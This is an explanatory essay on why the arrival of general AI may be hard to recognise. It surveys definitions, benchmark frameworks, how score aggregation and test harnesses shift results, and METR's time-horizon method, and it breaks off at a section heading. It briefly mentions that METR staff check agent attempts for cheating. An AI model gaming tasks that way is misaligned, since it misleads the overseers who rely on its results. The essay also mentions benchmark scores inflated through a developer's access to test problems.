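# Why the arrival of general AI may be hard to recognise

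## What does it mean to say that general AI may arrive without anyone being sure?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explicitly aims to build it, and many researchers elsewhere share that goal. People disagree about how to define AGI precisely and whether existing systems already qualify.

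The claim is that the world could go from not having general AI to having it without any moment at which informed people agree that this has happened. Fiction, by contrast, tends to give the arrival a date. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* went into operation on 12 January 1992, and that Skynet, in the early *Terminator* films, awoke on 29 August 1997. Many people expect the same of real AI, believing that one day it will not exist, the next day it will, and everyone will know.

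### Where the terms come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared whether such systems could replace people in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle, not whether they were conscious. He also doubted that AI would ever neatly match human abilities, and expected it to evolve through odd forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

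Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase, and it was later coined again. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and told it again to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. TIME also reports that Gubrud used the term first and that Legg then came up with it independently.

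Goertzel had reservations about every word of the phrase. He pointed out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. But the word "general" did distinguish such AI from narrow AI, such as a chess program. It did not originally mean "as good as a person". Musser explains that generality and ability are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore holds that general AI arrived with those models. Someone who expects a general system also to match people in every area will disagree.

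The newer term "transformative AI" focuses on a system's effects on the world rather than its capabilities. Karnofsky (2016) introduced it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was about to make the risks of AI a priority. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, a deliberately high threshold. Open Philanthropy later published a note distinguishing the idea from looser uses of "transformative technologies" and from a fourth industrial revolution.

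Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, which any one of several developments would satisfy. One is AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Another is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving such a transition. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also count if they became the main driver themselves. Somebody could in principle check the criterion about jobs when a system appears, because it concerns what AI could do, but only later observers can say whether a technology has become widely credited with driving the transition.

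Some scholars had adopted the term "transformative AI" by the time *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* was published in 2019, because AI might transform society without human-level cognitive abilities. A system that greatly sped up one important science but failed at most other work could be transformative without being general, while a general system would not transform anything until people used it.

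The distinction matters because a single present-day model can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern researchers often call jaggedness. Developers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine with a good mark on a human exam may be unable to do what a person with that mark can do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect it to last years, while others expect it to last days.

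### Altman's version, and four claims inside it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a short and much-repeated statement of the gradual view on 1 October 2024. The occasion was a conference for software developers that Willison (2024), in *OpenAI DevDay*, wrote up the next day, and the transcript is in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, recalled the older picture, in which people would go to sleep in a world without AGI and wake up in a world with it. He no longer believed in it, and neither did Altman, who expected a blurry period along a smooth curve. Most people, he said, "looking back at history, won't agree, like, when that milestone was hit". (It was a later headline that turned "most people" into historians.)

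Altman's precedent for this was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He had always thought of the test as a clear milestone, but AI passed it over a fuzzy period and, as he remembered it, no one cared. He allowed one possible exception, an AI system materially better at AI research than the whole of OpenAI. That would feel to him like an important discontinuity, although he immediately added that it was probably still wrong to think of it that way.

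In another interview that year, quoted in Scientific American, Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the stage at which AI surpasses people.

Remarks like these run together several claims that are logically independent:

- No agreed sign will come beforehand.
- There is no sharp line to cross.
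- The effects will lag behind the ability.
- No announcement will settle the matter.

Each of them can hold while another fails.

General AI could, for instance, arrive without any warning and still be impossible to overlook. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes such a case. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, expected some symptoms in the preceding years, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. But he thought the event that set things off would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters in models that had so far been inert. Intelligence would then increase in a runaway process, faster than any earlier technical revolution, and the human era might be over in a month or two, or in a day or two.

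An announcement can settle whether general AI has arrived even if there is no sharp boundary to cross. Childhood ends gradually, with no biological fact that determines the day, but many countries set adulthood at eighteen by law, and this mostly ends arguments about who may vote. Governments and companies could in principle do the same for general AI by agreeing in advance on a test and on who marks it.

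Whether general AI has a sharp threshold is a separate question from whether progress towards it is smooth. A threshold is the level of ability or effect at which general AI exists under a given definition. Steady progress could carry AI over a sharp threshold, just as water that warms steadily still boils at a definite temperature. A sudden jump, on the other hand, could leave it unclear whether general AI had arrived. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. Even a ten-year jump could produce a system that counts as general AI under some definitions but not others.

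The effects of general AI could be slow to appear even if everyone agreed that it had arrived. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare general AI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt that the project had reached its goal, and because the consequences for the war and world politics came quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that general AI will have neither property. Even if AI systems reached a threshold that everyone accepted, they argue, firms would still have to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves, and lawmakers would have to write rules. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through firms and institutions. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might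 have already "whooshed by"*, Altman has suggested that general AI may already have arrived in this way, with surprisingly little effect on society.

The opposite combination is just as coherent. Ability might increase gradually, with no threshold at any point, while each small improvement changes people's work within weeks of its release.

Announcements can fail to settle whether a goal has been reached, even when the goal is precisely defined. In September 1909, Frederick Cook and Robert Peary declared within days of each other that they had reached the North Pole on separate expeditions. The pole has an exact location, but people have argued about both men's claims ever since because outsiders had little to go on except the explorers' own records. A developer that announced general AI based on tests in its own laboratory could meet the same doubts, even from people who accepted its definition.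 It would also have a large financial stake in the answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

### Before, at the time and in retrospect

People might recognise general AI before it arrives, as it arrives, or only in hindsight. The claim that there will be no agreed sign is about the period before it arrives. That claim matters most to people who want to prepare, and it does not address how clear the arrival will be afterwards.

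The other claims all concern whether people could recognise general AI at the time it arrives. If there is no sharp line, observers cannot point to a moment when it was crossed. If effects lag, they cannot infer the ability from changes in the world. If announcements do not settle the matter, they cannot take someone's word for it. Many people may still feel certain, but they would not agree on whether general AI had arrived. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, for example, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it, while to other people the improvement looked marginal at best.

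Looking back helps with some of these difficulties more than with others. When effects lag, people can trace them to the systems that caused them once they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that this is the only meaningful way to judge, since a system's impact depends on what people do with it after its release. Karnofsky's criterion of wide credit requires a similar wait.

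If there is no clear threshold for general AI, the passage of time will not create one, though its absence may come to matter less. Everyone agrees that the Industrial Revolution happened, even though no one can give an exact date for it. Altman predicted in 2024 that people would disagree about when the milestone was reached, but they could still all agree by then that it had been reached.

### The case that nobody could miss it

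One objection is that nobody could overlook a system that could do all human intellectual work. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this objection but state it fairly when they ask, if general AI is so momentous, "shouldn't it be obvious when it has been built?"

Much of the reasoning is already in Gubrud's paper. Gubrud concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. A machine that matched people at every kind of thinking would also not tire, and it would have fast calculation and whole databases directly to hand. Its owners could make as many copies as manufacturing allowed, without spending twenty years educating each one.

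Intellectual work also includes designing AI. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, argued in the 1960s that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Long before that point, employers could give a fully general system any desk job, and laboratories could give it any problem. Some surely would, and the results would be hard to hide.

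Someone who expects general AI to be obvious once it exists can still accept that it may arrive without warning. They can also accept a long period of uneven abilities, in which machines overtake people at one task after another but the remaining gaps keep them from doing whole jobs. On this view, general AI exists only once the last important gap closes, and its arrival is then obvious. The view is incompatible only with a long period in which machines have the full range of abilities and competent observers still dispute that they do.

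The Chinese commentator Hu Zhe argued in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that if AI had really crossed the threshold, people should have stopped disputing it. Hu was writing a week after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", and took the continuing dispute as evidence that general AI had not yet arrived.

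## Can the threshold for general AI be defined?

The people disputing whether general AI has arrived mean different things by the term, so Hu cannot infer from their continuing dispute that it has not. Hu's article in Huxiu lists four conflicting definitions. OpenAI defines general AI by economic value, and Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it by how far a system speeds up research. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines it by how efficiently a system learns. A model can therefore meet one definition and fail another even if everyone has judged the model correctly.

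### Effects, inner workings and behaviour

In their essay on milestones, which also ran in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of general AI by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests. They find a fatal flaw in each kind and conclude that nobody will know when somebody has built general AI.

The best-known definition of general AI by its effects comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor grant that such systems would unquestionably matter, but object that the definition describes the state of the world, which nobody can test in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which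 they think society should not and will not allow. They see a similar confusion in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's account of "powerful AI", which lists abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, alongside permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. They add that until AI has spread everywhere, nobody will know whether it could even in theory automate real work, because no simulated workplace is messy enough to test this.

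A fair comparison between a person and an AI system should give both the same permissions. A human researcher cannot run trials on patients without an ethics committee's approval either, and that doesn't mean the researcher lacks ability. The comparison also doesn't have to wait until AI is used everywhere. Doctors learn whether a drug works from a trial on some thousands of patients, and employers could similarly try a system in a few hundred real occupations. This would not show what the economy will look like in twenty years, but it would give strong evidence about whether the system outperforms people at most of today's work. However, such a trial would be slow, and developers replace their models every few months, so the system could be out of date before the trial ended.

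A better objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor also make, is that the threshold shifts as people's work changes. When AI automates a task, the price of that task falls and workers move to other tasks, so "most economically valuable work" comes to mean different work. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI avoids this problem by referring to jobs as they stood in 2016.

No one has shown that any 2026 model meets the charter's definition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but gave no result for it on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the results that OpenAI did give. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which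 resembles ordinary office processes. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, Wu (2026) explains the gap by saying that Astra can match or beat people on tasks with clear rules and checkable answers, but still often fails at long tasks with vague goals.

Definitions of general AI based on inner workings require a system to understand causes, reason, plan and learn as people do. Researchers have great trouble observing any of this directly, so they test behaviour instead, as Turing did. Engineers then build systems that pass the test without the inner workings it was meant to reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside, partly because they care about impact and expect AI with uneven abilities to change society long before it resembles people in every respect. That is a good reason given their interests, but it doesn't make the definitions less useful to a cognitive scientist who wants to know whether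 machines think as people do.

Most current definitions are about behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores. Developers are known to improve these scores without making the system equally useful. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved more than a quarter of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark and had access to the test problems while developing the model. Private questions and outside auditors can address this problem, but they do less about Melanie Mitchell's worry that a machine may pass a human exam without being able to do the work. David Rein of the evaluation group METR shares that worry in the same article.

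Narayanan and Kapoor want a definition that describes the system itself, that people can check on the day of release, and that predicts how the system will affect the world. They make a strong case that no existing definition meets all three criteria. But many purposes don't require all three. A laboratory deciding how closely to guard a model needs to know what the model can do, but doesn't need a forecast of economic growth.

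### Levels instead of a line

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid. Their paper, "Levels of AGI", bases its approach on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The grid's two axes, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), are performance and generality. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", meaning how the system compares with people at a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also hold that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not necessary for it.

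Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Above a first level called "Emerging", a general system is:

- "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks
- "Expert" at the 90th percentile
- "Virtuoso" at the 99th
- "Superhuman" if it exceeds everyone

*Levels of AGI* rates AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as "Virtuoso" but narrow. It rates general systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI". Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still left AI at that level.

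The threshold depends heavily on the word "skilled". As Todd observes, employers do not fill most jobs with randomly chosen people. A model that knows more tax law than 99% of adults but less than the typical tax lawyer would be at the 99th percentile of the population but below the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The word "most" is also ambiguous, because there is no agreed list of tasks or agreed way to count them. Writing emails, for example, could count as one task or fifty.

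Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid treats generality as a choice between narrow and general. They propose five degrees of it, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Their scheme describes systems more finely, but it has more boundaries for people to argue over.

### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to set a numerical threshold. It informally defines general AI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how people's results in different mental tests correlate. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, adapts the tests to machines, and gives each ability a tenth of the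 total score, with 100% meaning general AI.

| Ability (10 points each) | A task of the kind involved | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
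| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
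| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The score of zero for memory storage matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to amnesia, since the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. They also warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. A model with a very long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can hold a whole code library in view and seem to remember it, but this takes a lot of computation and stops working when a job needs weeks of accumulated experience.

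The published scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't show where the models of late 2026 stand. There is some evidence that the gap in the weakest ability remains in Astra, a much stronger model. Huxiu notes that when Astra is given an unfamiliar puzzle, it invents a compact notation, but then discards it instead of building on it in later tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on several criteria, rates this approach highly because it draws on a century of test construction and specifies exactly whom it compares machines with. The paper adds that the underlying theory had nothing to do with AI, but someone still had to choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results for machines, and should disclose those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues do so, calling equal weights one of many possible configurations and recommending that people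 report the whole profile along with the total.

### Profiles without a verdict

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's more recent framework, co-written by Shane Legg, gives no total score. It also has ten headings: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

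Testers would give an AI system a broad set of private tasks that outsiders have checked, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of the ten headings, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system below the human median on even one heading has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each and probably does well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

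Legg uses "minimal AGI" for something close to the middle case, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. He uses "full AGI" for an agent that covers the whole range of human thought, including the feats of exceptional people. The distinction helps because many arguments about whether AGI exists are between someone who has a typical person in mind and someone who has Einstein in mind. The word "typically" is still vague, but people can at least measure a human median.

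No real system has a published profile yet. Burnell and colleagues draw three hypothetical ones, and say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Wu writes that Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle have offered $200,000 in prizes for tests in five poorly covered areas.

The frameworks of Burnell and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues both start from the scientific study of human thought, but they count different things. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI*, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues also make social cognition one of their ten abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several others. A slow system with strong social skills would therefore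 do better in Burnell and colleagues' framework. Frameworks also differ in the people they compare systems with. *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues' later framework, from the same company, uses ordinary adults. A system could therefore outperform the ordinary sample and still fall short of "Competent" in *Levels of AGI*.

### How the arithmetic moves the date

Even people who agree on the abilities and the tests still have to choose how to combine the results. Suppose an imaginary system scores 95 on nine abilities and 20 on the tenth, and the threshold is 80. Its average is (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5, so it passes if only the average has to reach the threshold, but it fails if every ability does. If the weak ability gains 5 points with each new release and the others stay the same, the system needs twelve more releases to close the 60-point gap and pass the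 stricter rule. That would take six years for a developer that releases two models a year.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that the average and the minimum are two ends of a continuous family. Raise each score to some power p, average the results, and then take the p-th root:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down further. It becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. For the imaginary system the rules give the following:

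| Rule | Score | Releases until it reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.5 | Already there |
| Geometric mean | 81.3 | Already there |
| Harmonic mean | 69.1 | 3 |
| Minimum | 20 | 12 |

The same pattern appears in real scores. Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5, taking its ordinary average as 58%, one point above the published total. The harmonic mean was zero because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Fourati's own measure, which averages the results over all values of p between −1 and 1, was 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

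Fourati thinks 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar visual puzzles. Versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. But Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, has since scored 35.69% on the test's public leaderboard. If a small puzzle-solver can do that well, being close to ARC-AGI-2 scores is weak evidence that a measure of general intelligence is right.

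The minimum is not obviously the correct rule either. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a strict version, in which a system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system must clear a threshold in every family. Many people would fail a rule like that. A deaf person, for example, would score very low on auditory processing despite having general intelligence. The minimum rule makes more sense for abilities on which nearly everything else depends, and memory storage is a good candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storage, and would be seriously impaired despite its high total.

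Their own definition partly avoids the problem because it places general AI at 100%. An average can reach 100% only if every ability does, so the average and the minimum are equal at that point. Below it, the average can be higher than the minimum, so someone who reads 57% as "more than halfway" may overlook abilities that score lower.

### One model, two scores

A score also depends on what testers connect to the model. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show this most clearly. The test puts a player into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

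The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model receives everything it needs to solve each game but carries forward only the notes it writes. In the "provider adapter" harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. The best scores came at different settings for how long Astra reasoned, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the provider adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

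OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect five weeks earlier. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both features, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with 99.9%. But ARC Prize's later runs with Astra are consistent with this explanation.

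There is a good case for either number. A person playing the games remembers earlier thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that erases the model's thoughts puts it at an odd disadvantage. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing whole systems, since developers deploy models together with tools and memory. They admit that this is awkward, much like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, and they ask that people in the comparison get the same tools. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under those conditions.

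About 500 members of the public took part in ARC Prize's tests, and people can solve all the games. But because the score rewards efficiency, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public set. Astra's lower score of 62.7% may therefore already be better than a typical person's, although it was on different games. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

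If someone had announced in advance that 80% on ARC-AGI-3 meant general AI, Astra would have qualified in one harness and failed in the other, with no change to the model. The gap persisted in the December 2026 results that Faisal reports. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%, which would just have passed the 80% threshold.

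Sometimes it is even unclear which model should get credit for a result. AGI Society gives the example of OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Their joint result is not evidence of what Astra can do alone.

Tests like these also become less useful as AI systems improve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the test in the spring of 2026. By September, scores in one harness were close to the maximum, and ARC Prize now plans to release a successor in early 2027 that tests the ability to invent new ideas. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It did not describe Astra as AGI, because the test's games are closed-ended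 and predictable in ways that the real world is not.

### Those who think it has already happened

Some people think this raises the threshold after machines have already met it. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the first language models were already general, pointing out that they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains the argument, predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so Agüera y Arcas suspects that mastering language gives a machine a route to all other abilities. Someone who loses language after brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess, but language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, so there is no fixed list of things a user can ask of them.

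Early in 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either, and that current language models are already generally intelligent. After Astra's release, the consultancy Forrester took a middle position in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

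Joscha Bach, another veteran of AGI research, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, or use huge amounts of computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better. Like Chollet's definition, this standard concerns how a system acquires its abilities, so no score for present abilities could show that a system meets it. It is also stricter than the human standard, since by Bach's description the system would learn much better than people do.

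Ben Goertzel bases his objection on his own experience with Astra. He finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system could be human-level AI without exceeding Goertzel's abilities, but a lack of creativity might disqualify it if creativity is one of the abilities that count. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list of ten abilities because they doubt it can be isolated and measured objectively. They test related abilities, such as flexible thinking, instead.

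The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the quality of the evidence in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI, asks how robust Astra's abilities are, and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus, who also helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, has switched standards. The complaint has some force, but a list fixed in advance is the best protection against changing the standard later, and critics can say which items they think are too hard.

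Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of things it can do and Bach cares about how it learns. The dispute with Marcus is partly factual, and better tests could narrow it.

### Grains and heaps

Even if everyone adopted one definition and had excellent tests, the threshold could still be vague. Philosophers have discussed this problem since antiquity using the example of a heap of sand. A million grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But repeating this step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

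Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in the paradox of the heap. Some hold that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, but that nobody can know it. Others hold that for some numbers of grains there is no fact about whether they are a heap, or that "this is a heap" can be partly true. Nearly all accept that a million grains are a heap and one grain is not.

The same argument works for general AI. Suppose a system does every kind of intellectual work as well as the best people, and then becomes very slightly worse at one task. It seems unreasonable to say that it is no longer general AI. Yet enough such changes would reduce it to a pocket calculator. Burnell and colleagues note that the earlier "Levels of AGI" framework treats intelligence as continuous and as having many dimensions. Having many dimensions makes the threshold even harder to define, because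 AI can fall short of it in many ways. Piles of sand differ mainly in the number of grains, but one AI system may have poor memory and another poor judgement. People who agree about every heap may still disagree about which of these systems is closer to general intelligence.

Vagueness does not show that general AI is impossible or meaningless, just as the vagueness of "heap" does not show that there are no heaps. It also does not settle whether general AI has arrived. Hu's inference fails because, if competent people who share a definition cannot agree about a system, it is probably a borderline case rather than a clear "no". Hu can conclude only that today's AI is not yet a clear "yes".

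A threshold set by agreement, like the legal age of adulthood, can still be useful, but some work better than others. The 0.08% blood alcohol limit for drivers in many American states works because blood alcohol tracks the risk of a crash and a cheap device can measure it. Thresholds for general AI do worse on both counts, because test scores are only loosely linked to effects in the world and, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, can depend heavily on the equipment used.

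A threshold can be exact and still fail to measure what people care about. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be checked in a company's accounts, but, as they observe, the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. They also define several more specific kinds of AI that could matter a great deal, including AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen and AI that can carry out all of AI research without human input. Such systems could arrive before or after general AI.

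## Do AI abilities rise smoothly or in jumps?

A vague threshold makes general AI's arrival hard to recognise only if AI stays near that threshold for a while. If one release took AI from clearly below every definition of general AI to clearly above all of them, there would be no borderline cases to argue about. People may argue about such cases for years if abilities rise in small steps.

Most benchmarks cover too short a stretch of progress to show whether AI abilities rise smoothly or in jumps. Early models score close to zero, later ones close to 100%, and the benchmark separates only the few models in between. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, therefore devised the time horizon, a measure with no fixed maximum. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

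### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The group publishes its results on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks whose results a computer can check. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
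2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no successful times, researchers estimate the length.
3. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on a computer, attempts each task several times. Staff check for cheating, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
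4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve, which METR (2026) writes with logarithms, is equivalent to this:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

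An AI with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. People often think this means the AI can work alone for two hours, but agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies by task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours are how long the task would take a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knew it well would often need less time.

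### Seven years of doubling

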